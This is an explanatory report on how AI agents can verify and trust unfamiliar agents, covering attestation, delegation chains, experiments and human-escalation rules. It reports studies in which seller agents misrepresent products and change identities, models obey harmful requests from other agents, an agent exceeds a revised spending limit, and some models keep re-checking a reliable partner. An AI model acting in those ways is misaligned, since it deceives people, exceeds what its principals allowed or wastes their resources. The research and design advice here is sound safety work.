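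Song explains that the guarantees are weaker because the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and low-level software, and trust the chip to resist attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The method also works only on chips with the right features, which Song says Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium lack.

Unlike a proof of inference, secure hardware can also protect the price list. If the attested program deletes each file after translating it, and its only output is the translation it returns to the buyer, the operator has no ordinary way to obtain the prices. But the chip attests only that the program matches a particular measurement, so someone has to inspect the program to establish that it behaves this way. If the program contains a language model, it could still mistranslate a clause or follow instructions hidden in the contract.

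### Linking claims to physical records

The Polish supplier's agent might say that the supplier's parts meet the specification and that its finances are sound. The machinery company's purchasing agent also has to decide whether to believe this. Proofs about software do not help with claims about factories or finances, and the records that would settle them are confidential.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, uses a similar example to explain its work. It announced its launch on November 9, 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. It argues that human auditors, who check such claims today, are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

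CCTI plans to attach attestations to data at its source and then combine them into proofs that don't disclose the data. For example, an electricity meter in a supplier's factory could sign each reading. The supplier's agent could then prove that the year's total was below a limit without revealing any single reading.

The proof would show that the total follows from the signed readings, but not that the meter was accurate or that all of the factory's electricity passed through it. Someone would still have to inspect the installation, though one inspection could support many later proofs. The centre is still building these tools and describes their effect on agreements between agents as a hypothesis. It has given no figures for their cost or speed.

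### Reading another agent's code

Software agents might be able to assess each other in ways that people can't. ARIA lists several possibilities, including reading another agent's code, simulating it to see what it would do, and making a verifiable commitment to a future action. An agent could, for instance, prove that it had erased a file or given up the ability to take certain actions.

Open-source game theory studies what happens when programs can read each other's code. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies it to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is normally the better choice. If both players are programs that simulate each other, they may never finish, because each simulation contains another.

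Critch, Dennis and Russell avoid the endless loop with a program that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the search limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

The two programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. From the code, one can prove that if a short enough proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the programs can find this proof, so they both cooperate. A program that always cheats gains nothing from them, because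 they will find no proof that it cooperates.

Small differences in design can reverse the outcome. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat, the same argument applies to the statement that both cheat. Both programs then cheat, even though their rule looks more generous. Reading each other's code is therefore not enough to make agents cooperate.

Large neural networks do not directly meet the assumptions of these results. The theory uses short programs whose behavior can be derived from their code. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody has a practical way to prove from them that the model will translate honestly in every situation. Many operators also keep the weights secret.

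If the weights are public, the purchasing agent could run its own copy of the translator and see how it handles a sample contract. But this is only another trial, and the real translator might receive different search results or make different random choices. Its operator might also run a different model, unless a proof or secure hardware rules this out. Access to the weights would also help an attacker search for inputs that make the translator fail.

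A more realistic approach is to wrap the model in a small, readable program that blocks every outgoing connection except the one that returns the translation. The purchasing agent could read the program's code, and secure hardware could attest that the program is running. This would bind the translator in advance without requiring anyone to predict what the language model will write.

### Relying on another agent's checks

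Checking becomes harder when the hired agent subcontracts part of the work. Suppose the purchasing agent (A) hires the translator (B), which passes the liability clauses to a legal specialist (C). A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists. B may also want to keep C secret so that A does not hire C directly.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agent it hired. B would review C's clauses, sign a report on their quality and the resources C used, and include that report when it delivers the contract. A would then check B's own work and confirm that B has signed for C's. If C's mistake cost the company money, the company would hold B responsible, and B could seek compensation from C under their separate agreement.

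A's protection depends on how well B checks C's work. If C gets 10% of its jobs wrong and B catches four in five of those errors, 2% of the jobs reach A with a mistake, compared with 10% if B signs without looking. The signature is equally valid in both cases, so A can't tell from it whether B checked. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, but A then depends partly on how well the certifier does its job.

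A could also recheck some of C's work itself. If A rechecks one job in ten and B never checks any, A will find an error about once every 100 jobs. This could work for a company that sends B thousands of jobs, but it is too slow to help with a stranger.

Instructions can also lose meaning as agents pass them on. The company might tell B to keep the contract confidential, and B might ask C only for an accurate translation. Each request looks harmless on its own, so C has no reason to object or to protect the text. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is ambiguous in its context, even if it breaks no rule. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A translator that earns $30 has little reason to accept liability for a $3,000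 loss, so it would probably stop and ask.

A can avoid relying on B's report if C's work comes with evidence that A can check itself. For code, that evidence could be that it passes tests A wrote. For a translation, C could prove which model it ran, but A would still need B or another translator to judge whether the clauses are translated correctly.

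## How language-model agents treat new partners in experiments

The purchasing agent could let its language model read the translator's card and reviews, decide whether to hire the translator, and choose how closely to check its work. This is simpler than writing trust rules in code, but it is safe only if the model judges strangers well. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave models unfamiliar partners and recorded what the models did.

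### A game in which checking costs money

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents pay to avoid relying on a partner. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a password with four parts. Each agent holds one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins, and in each round it can do one of three things:

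- Pass.
- Pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- Submit a password.

If an agent submits the correct password, everyone still alive escapes, but an agent that submits a wrong one dies. If nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score, and dead agents get nothing.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth is a scripted partner, and Chen chooses the games in which it answers correctly. The other agents can only infer its mistakes from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong password.

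Some models check all their partners more than other models do. To separate this general caution from trust, Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games, so every partner was a stranger to it. If the model with memory checked less than its copy did, Chen counted the difference as trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable partner | After a failure in the first game | Share of deaths from indecision |
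|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 99% |

The first four models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks when the partner was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how often it checked. GPT-5.4 mini made about 40% fewer checks, but it had made few to begin with, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant.

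Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at the scripted partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 3%. When these models later checked less, it was therefore mostly copies of themselves that they stopped checking. For these two models, the experiment measures trust in the team as a whole more than trust in the newcomer.

#### How failures changed the checking

In one version of the experiment, the partner failed in the first game and then answered correctly in the next ten. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked this partner more than one that had never failed, but less than they would have checked a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as if it had no memory of the earlier games. Sonnet checked this partner no more than one that had never failed.

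In another version, the partner was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Opus went from 1.3 checks per game to 2.5, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. Chen found that models cut back on checks within a few games when a partner was reliable from the start. They took longer after a failure, and most had not fully cut back by the eleventh game.

Models also differed in whom they checked. After a partner failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at it, the same share as they would have without the failure, and the rest at teammates that had not failed.

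Sonnet and Opus aimed a larger share of their checks at a partner that failed twice in a row than at one whose two failures were far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% at one that failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the models were redirecting checks rather than adding more.

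The Beta count would give both partners the same final score. A version that discounts old results would give the partner with the more recent failure a lower score, but the models trusted that partner more. Chen attributes this to the running summary that the models carry from game to game, which describes a partner as unreliable after two failures in a row.

A good start helped a partner that failed later when it was dealing with Opus, but not with GPT-5.1. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at the partner if it had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% if it had failed in games 1 and 2. For GPT-5.1, the shares were 92% and 82%.

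#### Why caution was deadly in this game

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six versions of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. In the versions with failures, 84% of GPT-5.1's agents survived, compared with 44% of Flash's. Nearly all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The ranking of the other models changed with the conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged more coins than Sonnet with a reliable partner (3.79 vs. 3.08) but fewer with one that failed in the first two games (1.92 vs. 2.71).

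The game penalizes waiting, so this result may not apply to work where a mistake does far more harm than a delay. For the Polish contract, relying on a bad translation costs the company 20 times as much as turning down a perfect translator.

The samples were also small, with five runs for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. Chen tested one scripted partner, which did not react to what the others did, and one set of payoffs. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, so a check always gave a clear answer, which is often not possible with a legal translation.

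### What models report about their trust

A simpler test would be to ask the model whether it trusts its partner. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared such answers with the models' behaviour. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and both agents in each conversation ran on the same model.

The researchers tried to build trust between two agents in three ways. In some conversations, the agents exchanged small talk for three turns. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written. In the rest, they changed one agent's instructions to say that it already had a relationship with the other, such as a long collaboration, and sometimes also added small talk.

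They then measured trust in three ways:

- A questionnaire of 18 questions, adapted from one that psychologists use for couples, asked the agent how far it could depend on its partner.
- In investment games, the agent chose how much of a budget to hand to its partner, with budgets as high as $100,000.
- In a persuasion test, the partner argued against the agent's usual answer to a contested question, or to a question about which of two politicians had done more good.

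The persuasion test used the same arguments every time, so any difference came from the conversation or instructions that preceded them. Every method of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, even small talk unrelated to the question. Gemini also generally invested more, but GPT-4o's investments hardly changed, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high.

The agents' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Buyl and colleagues describe the correlation between stated trust and behaviour, across the different ways of building trust, as "small to strongly negative". For example, small talk combined with a trusting instruction worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Telling an agent that its partner was another AI did little to raise trust.

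An agent that is easy to persuade may still not trust someone with a task. It might change its answer about a politician and still refuse to send a price list. Even so, the experiment gives the company a reason not to ask its purchasing agent how much it trusts the translator, and to be wary of letting the two talk before they agree on terms.

### Choosing from a list of strangers

Before the purchasing agent can trust a translator, it has to pick one, often from descriptions the candidates wrote themselves. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether sales language affects such choices. An agent read listings for two software tools and had to use one of the tools. The listings differed only in what Wang was testing, such as added praise, and Wang repeated every trial with their order reversed.

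When a tool's listing included four kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and claims of popularity, GPT-5.4 nano picked the tool 44 percentage points more often and GPT-5.4 mini 43 points more often. A checkable specification helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, both models favoured the one listed first by 72 points.

Praise led these two models to overlook numerical limits, but never to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Nano picked a tool whose limit was too small for the job in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. The hardest cases required converting units or noticing a small shortfall. Asked to handle a 300-megabyte file, nano chose a praised tool with a 5-megabyte limit over one with a 2-gigabyte limit in 80% of trials.

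These results come from two small models, and Wang calls them provisional until human raters finish assessing the phrases. In a looser, exploratory test, five models from three companies all favoured the listing with more sales language. A translator's agent card is also a self-written description, so sales language there could have the same effect.

Warning the agent that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. Showing the tools' limits as separate data fields worked better. It raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% when the sales text was removed, and to 75% when the sales text stayed next to the fields.

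*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that when agents report their own quality, those that exaggerate most attract the most tasks over time. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that an agent can report a mistaken estimate of its own ability without lying, so the problem remains even when every agent is cooperative.

Traits unrelated to capability can also affect which partners agents choose. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents chose between partners with different personalities while the experiment controlled for capability. They almost never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced ones, although in human teams agreeableness is among the personality traits that best predict good performance.

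### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents shop on behalf of consumers. The agents search for restaurants or contractors, ask other agents about prices and services, receive offers and pay. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. If all the offers are equally good, taking the first saves time without any loss. But when speed brings such a large advantage, a translator has more reason to answer quickly than to translate well.

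When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases as a result.

The researchers also let businesses put false or manipulative claims in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the manipulative businesses.

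Training can reduce the first-offer habit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which a seller agent received similar opening bids from three buyers. Before training, it pursued the buyer whose bid was slightly higher and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, it tested all three buyers before settling on one and captured 84.7%.

### Deferring to other agents

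After the purchasing agent contacts a translator, it may have to decide whether to believe what the translator says. Suppose the translator insists that a clause makes the supplier liable for late delivery, but the purchasing agent reads the clause as making the buyer liable.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open models questions with a single correct answer and told them that seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when they had no information about the participants, and 17.4% of the time when the participants were described as AI assistants. When the participants were described as humans, the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no information.

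Even meaningless labels affected models' answers. Models told they belonged to a blue group adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from other blue members and 4.2% when it came from a green group. Across all kinds of groups, a single participant with the correct answer did not help if it belonged to the majority's group, and made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake if it came from an opposing group. This could cause trouble for teams that combine agents from different companies, because the agent that spots an error may be from a different company than the others.

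Letting the models reason before they answered cut the figure from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. A purchasing agent that has to answer instantly may therefore be easier to mislead than one with time to reason.

Language models are much more likely to adopt an answer when it is attributed to experts. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models by telling them that nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it on 36.5% of reading questions if it came from "experts" and 16.0% if it came from other language models. With no outside opinion, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so the opinions of other language models had little effect. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

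The experts existed only as a word in the prompt. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar effect with a note saying that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. The study also found that deferring to sources and agreeing with users depend on partly separate processes inside a model. Training a model to disagree with its user may therefore not teach it to question a document or another agent.

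These experiments tested only which answers models adopt. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) examines whether models follow other agents' instructions, and reports that every model it tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat another agent's message as if it came from the principal.

Trust can also make an agent reveal too much. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) set the level of trust between agents to low, medium or high, and found that the agents shared more unnecessary information as trust rose. The purchasing agent could therefore be more likely to leave the confidential prices in the contract if it were told to trust the translator.

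*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) varied how reliable a model's peers had been and found that models sometimes trusted unreliable ones. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tries to correct this by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, to teach agents to recognise which peers are reliable.

### When the stranger is also a language model

How honestly the translator treats new customers may depend on the model it runs on. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Each market lasted ten rounds, and they ran each version five times.

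Sellers could make a good product for $4 and sell it for $8, or make a poor one for $2 and sell it for $3. They could also advertise a poor product as good and sell it for $8, which earned them $6 instead of the $4 they made on a good product and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then left a positive or negative rating.

During the game, the researchers interviewed the sellers about hypothetical situations. Each question offered one option that exploited a weakness in the rating system and one that did not. The interviews did not enter the sellers' memory.

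| Situation in the interview | Answers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| This is the last round before the market closes | 100.0% |
| The seller can erase its bad reviews by taking a new identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers cannot see the seller's history | 43.4% |
| The seller can cut its prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

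The questions practically suggested the dishonest option, and cutting prices isn't dishonest in itself. But the sellers also cheated in the market, where they advertised 26% of their products as better than they were and took a new identity about 11 times per run.

In a separate comparison, Lei and colleagues added a warrant to the rating system. A seller could attach an $8 deposit to a product it advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. A seller that cheats under a warrant earns $6 but loses the $8 deposit if the buyer challenges, so cheating pays less than honesty once buyers challenge more than one in four of these sales.

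Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with warrants available. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the share of deceptive sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Buyers' total gain nearly doubled. Warrants were less effective when sellers read messages about a price war, reducing deceptive sales only from 9.8 to 8.0.

The study provides less evidence on whether ratings work, because every market in it had them. Buyers could also afford everything on offer and bought it all, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. The sellers were honest most of the time, even though cheating on every product would have been most profitable. The warrant results are more informative, although they come from one model that was already old when the study appeared.

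### Too much trust and too much caution

When agents make mistakes in choosing and believing strangers, they usually trust too much. They accept praise as evidence, take the first offer without comparing it with others, defer to anyone labelled an expert, and become easier to persuade after small talk. The buyers in Lei and colleagues' market made a similar mistake when they ignored the ratings. All of these errors help a dishonest translator, which can write a flattering card and answer within a second.

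Code outside the model can prevent many of these problems. For the Polish contract, it could collect offers for five minutes, remove the sales text, shuffle the candidates and show the model only prices, limits and verified credentials. It could also restrict messages between the agents to the terms of the job and mark everything the translator sends as information rather than instructions. The model would still compare the candidates, which is useful when a job has unusual requirements.

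Excess caution appears mainly in Chen's game. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept paying to check a partner that had never been wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a partner no credit for ten correct games after one mistake, and Opus and Sonnet rechecked teammates that had not failed. Telling a model to be more careful would worsen these habits, which in a company would waste money on checks and could shut out an honest newcomer after one bad job.

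How much checking is excessive depends on how much damage a failure would do. The models that did well in Chen's game cut most of their checks within a few games. For the Polish contract, the Beta count justifies checks until the translator has done 93 clean jobs. A model that cut its checks after five would trust the translator far too early, though the same habit won coins in the game. Chen did not vary the payoffs, so the experiment did not test whether the models would check more when more was at stake. The company could use code to decide when to check, based on the translator's record and the possible loss, and have the model do the checking.

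### Why each new model needs its own tests

A company that has tested its purchasing agent cannot assume the results will hold after it upgrades the model. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4o was often swayed by manipulative descriptions, while its successor GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them. An upgrade can also introduce a new bias. A business's place in the search results had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, but in Wang's exploratory test Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. The tasks were different, so the change of model may not be the only cause of the difference.

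Models from the same family can also have different preferences. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and calculated how much each would pay for one extra point in the guest rating. The amount was $107 a night for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 mini, and $500 for GPT-5.4 nano. Given the same choices, the average price of the hotels each model booked ranged from $247 to $393.

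More capable models chose more consistently in Kireyev's test, but capability did not predict whether they preferred low prices or high quality. Five of the weaker models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time. Upgrading the model may therefore make a purchasing agent more predictable without bringing its preferences closer to the company's.

Behaviour sometimes carries over from a model to its successor. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, both picked the first hotel 88.2% of the time. But the company has to test the new model to find out whether the behaviour has carried over.

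The company could test cheaply for a bias towards the first-listed candidate by showing the model 100 pairs of equally good translators in random order. A model without the bias would pick the first one about half the time, and a result outside 40% to 60% would suggest a real preference. Chen's method needs only ordinary access to a model and modest computing power, and the company could replace the coins and deaths with its own costs.

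## Setting the rules for when a person must decide

A person can approve a rule once, and software can then apply it to every stranger the purchasing agent meets. Armesto and Kolb point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. They use the term "delegation envelope" for the actions these rules authorise in advance. An agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks a person at its edge. Outside it, the agent escalates the decision or does nothing.

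Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It has to refer international trips, visa risks and larger fare increases to a person. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on a working system.

### A rule set for first meetings

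In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe software that first blocks any action that matches a deny rule, then approves any that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. If the categories are too coarse, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, the rules become a burden to maintain.

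The machinery company could add a step before the allow rules, so that a badly written allow rule cannot let a dangerous job through. The $50 limit below is an example.

| Order | Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | The identity check fails, an issuer has revoked the credential, or the stranger asks for passwords or access the task doesn't need |
| 2 | Escalate | The action is irreversible, the task involves sensitive data, exposure is above $50, or the evidence conflicts |
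| 3 | Allow | The operator's domain is verified, the task is on an approved list, and software can check the result |
| 4 | Escalate | Anything else |

The Polish contract goes to a person at step 2 because its $3,000 exposure is far above the limit. A $5 request to convert a public parts catalogue from inches to millimetres passes at step 3 because the company can recalculate the figures itself.

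Most of these conditions are facts that ordinary code can check. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules for payments above a threshold and for emails to unfamiliar recipients, and adds a language model's judgment for destructive commands. The company could let a model send more jobs to a person than the fixed rules require, but not let it approve a job that the rules would escalate. A stranger that fooled the model could then do only what the fixed rules already permit.

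### What should always go to a person

Irreversible acts, such as signing a contract, deleting records or sending a confidential file, need a decision beforehand because a later check cannot undo them. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same distinction to failures during a job. An agent can automatically reassign a failed task whose effects are reversible, but a failure in a critical, irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person.

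A person should also decide whether to share sensitive data, because disclosure can't be undone either. The rule should cover combinations of files as well as single files, since a customer list and a price list may each seem harmless alone but be harmful if the same unfamiliar agent gets both.

If large sums require a person's review, the company has to add up everything it has at risk with each operator. Otherwise a translator could split a $500 job into ten $50 jobs and avoid review.

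Conflicting evidence also needs a person's judgment. Suppose a translator has 300 good ratings but failed the company's own test, or claims to be an old Warsaw firm but registered its domain last week. Averaging the evidence into one score would hide the contradiction. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) gives a hospital example in which one agent handles a patient's medication and another deals with the insurer. If their outputs conflict, the coordinating agent has to ask a clinician.

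An escalation is useful only if the agent waits for the answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until a person, or another agent with more authority, responds. The rules also need a default for when nobody responds. For the Polish contract, the purchasing agent could use the company's own sub-agent if no answer comes within 30 minutes. The reviewer should also be able to change the job before approving it, for instance by removing the prices.

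### A thousand first meetings a day

In this illustrative example, an organisation's agents have 1,000 first meetings a day that get past the deny rules, and a person takes two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours. If the rules escalate 3%, a person reviews 30 cases in one hour and software admits the other 970.

Suppose 1% of the admitted strangers cheat, the organisation can lose at most $50 to each, and checks catch 90% of the cheating before it costs anything. The expected loss is

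970 × 1% × $50 × 10% = $48.50 a day

At $30 an hour, reviewing the 970 by hand would cost $970 a day. Even a reviewer who caught every cheat would save only $48.50.

By the same arithmetic, the escalation limit could be much higher than $50. Each admitted stranger costs the organisation, on average, a thousandth of its exposure to that stranger, and a review costs $1, so even a perfect reviewer is worth paying for only when exposure is above $1,000. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad cases, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, breaks even at about $7,350. The lower limit, however, protects the organisation if its estimates are wrong.

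The $48.50 leaves out the 30 escalated cases, which may carry more risk than all the others combined. If each puts $3,000 at stake, the reviewer approves them all, and the other inputs stay the same, they add an expected loss of $90 a day. The reviewer should probably spend longer than two minutes on each.

The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Review time per day | Expected loss per day from admitted strangers |
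|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | $48.50 |
| 10,000 first meetings | 10 hours | $485 |
| 10% escalated | 3 hours 20 minutes | $45 |
| 10 minutes per review | 5 hours | $48.50 |
| 10% of admitted strangers cheat | 1 hour | $485 |
| Checks catch 50% | 1 hour | $242.50 |
| Exposure limit of $3,000 | 1 hour | $2,910 |
| 10% cheat, checks catch 50%, and the limit is $3,000 | 1 hour | $145,500 |

Escalating more cases at random barely reduces the loss. The exposure limit matters most here and is also the input the organisation controls most directly. The share of cheats is the hardest to control, because dishonest operators can learn the rules and design offers that pass them.

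The organisation can estimate that share by auditing a random sample of admitted strangers. Twenty audits a day at ten minutes each would take another 3 hours 20 minutes. If 10% of strangers cheat and auditors always recognise cheating, a day's audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one cheat. If 1% cheat, the chance is still 18%, so one bad case is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

### When many strangers fail together

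The same expected loss can come from frequent small losses or a rare large one. If the 970 strangers fail independently, the organisation loses $250 or more on about one day in 300. Now suppose they all use the same model, and on one day in 1,000 an attacker finds an input that makes them all fail and also gets past the checks. The average loss is still $48.50 a day, but the organisation loses $48,500 on that one day and nothing on the rest.

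A shared registry can fail in the same way. An attacker who steals its signing key could register hundreds of fake translators, and all of them would pass the identity check.

Several studies have measured how strongly language models' mistakes overlap:

- In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest agents on one model predicted about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Error correlations between different models imply that ten agents on different models would be worth about 2.2.
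- Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

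These results show that using several suppliers gives less protection than you would expect from their number. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how models behave instead of counting suppliers. The results come from quizzes and forecasts, so they don't show how often hired agents would fail on the same day.

The organisation could cap each model or registry at 20% of the day's admissions. A complete failure of one would then cost at most $9,700. But operators may not disclose their models, and Reid and colleagues consider dependence on common models unobservable in open environments. A limit on total exposure to new agents at any one time does not require that information. A $10,000 limit would allow 200 open jobs of $50 each.

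Correlated failures can also overwhelm the reviewer. If the registry goes offline, all 1,000 meetings lack evidence and the rules send every one to the reviewer, which means another 33 hours of work on the day when careful review matters most. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or calls in more reviewers.

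### Keeping track after admission

Each automatic decision should leave a record that someone can check later. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording the version of the rule, the result, the reason and any conditions attached. For a translator, the company should also keep the credentials, ratings and test results as they stood at the time. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the company can search these records for every other stranger it admitted under that rule.

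Settling a dispute with the translator's operator also requires the operator's own records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation in a shared framework sign a record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the organisation to its account but does not prove the account is true.

#### Checking again after a change

An approval can go out of date during a job. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorised its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realised it had meant $10,000 and lowered the limit. The agent had checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, and it agreed to a price above the new limit. To prevent this, *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking the approval against the current facts just before the agent acts.

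An unfamiliar agent may also change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes recording a fingerprint of an agent's definition at registration and comparing it with the running version before each task. This works for agents the company runs itself, but an outside operator could switch models and still report the old fingerprint, unless the company requires a proof of inference or evidence from secure hardware. When the company learns of an update, it can return the translator to the first-meeting rules and repeat its tests.

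#### Revocation that reaches subcontractors

If the company dismisses the translator, the legal specialist working for the translator should lose access too. But the specialist may also work for the company through another agent. *VERA* (2026) points out that ordinary revocation cancels a credential, but the company may need to cancel only one link between two agents. VERA removes that link and keeps any permission the specialist still has through another agent.

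Revocation also takes time to spread. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a banking system with ten agents and three levels of delegation. Agents kept acting while the revocation travelled down the chain, but they never exceeded the number of operations preset for each permission. A company can therefore limit the damage by making permissions expire after a few uses.

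*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the subcontractors below it lose their authority after a limited time. As with short-lived credentials, a brief network fault could interrupt honest work.

No revocation method can recall everything. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that cutting off every agent down the chain can stop too many agents and still miss a message or reservation that has already left the chain. If the specialist has already sent the clauses to another firm, the company has to contact that firm directly.

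### Who is liable

An AI agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so a person or an organisation bears the loss. In the United States, a contract made by software can bind a party if the software's action is legally attributable to that party, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). A recent California law also stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though other defences remain. The machinery company therefore shouldn't expect to escape a bad deal by blaming its purchasing agent.

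The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a widely adopted model law, lets individuals reverse some transactions that result from mistakes in dealing with automated agents (Stanford Law School, *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, 2025). Companies don't have this right, so a company would have to negotiate a similar one in its contract.

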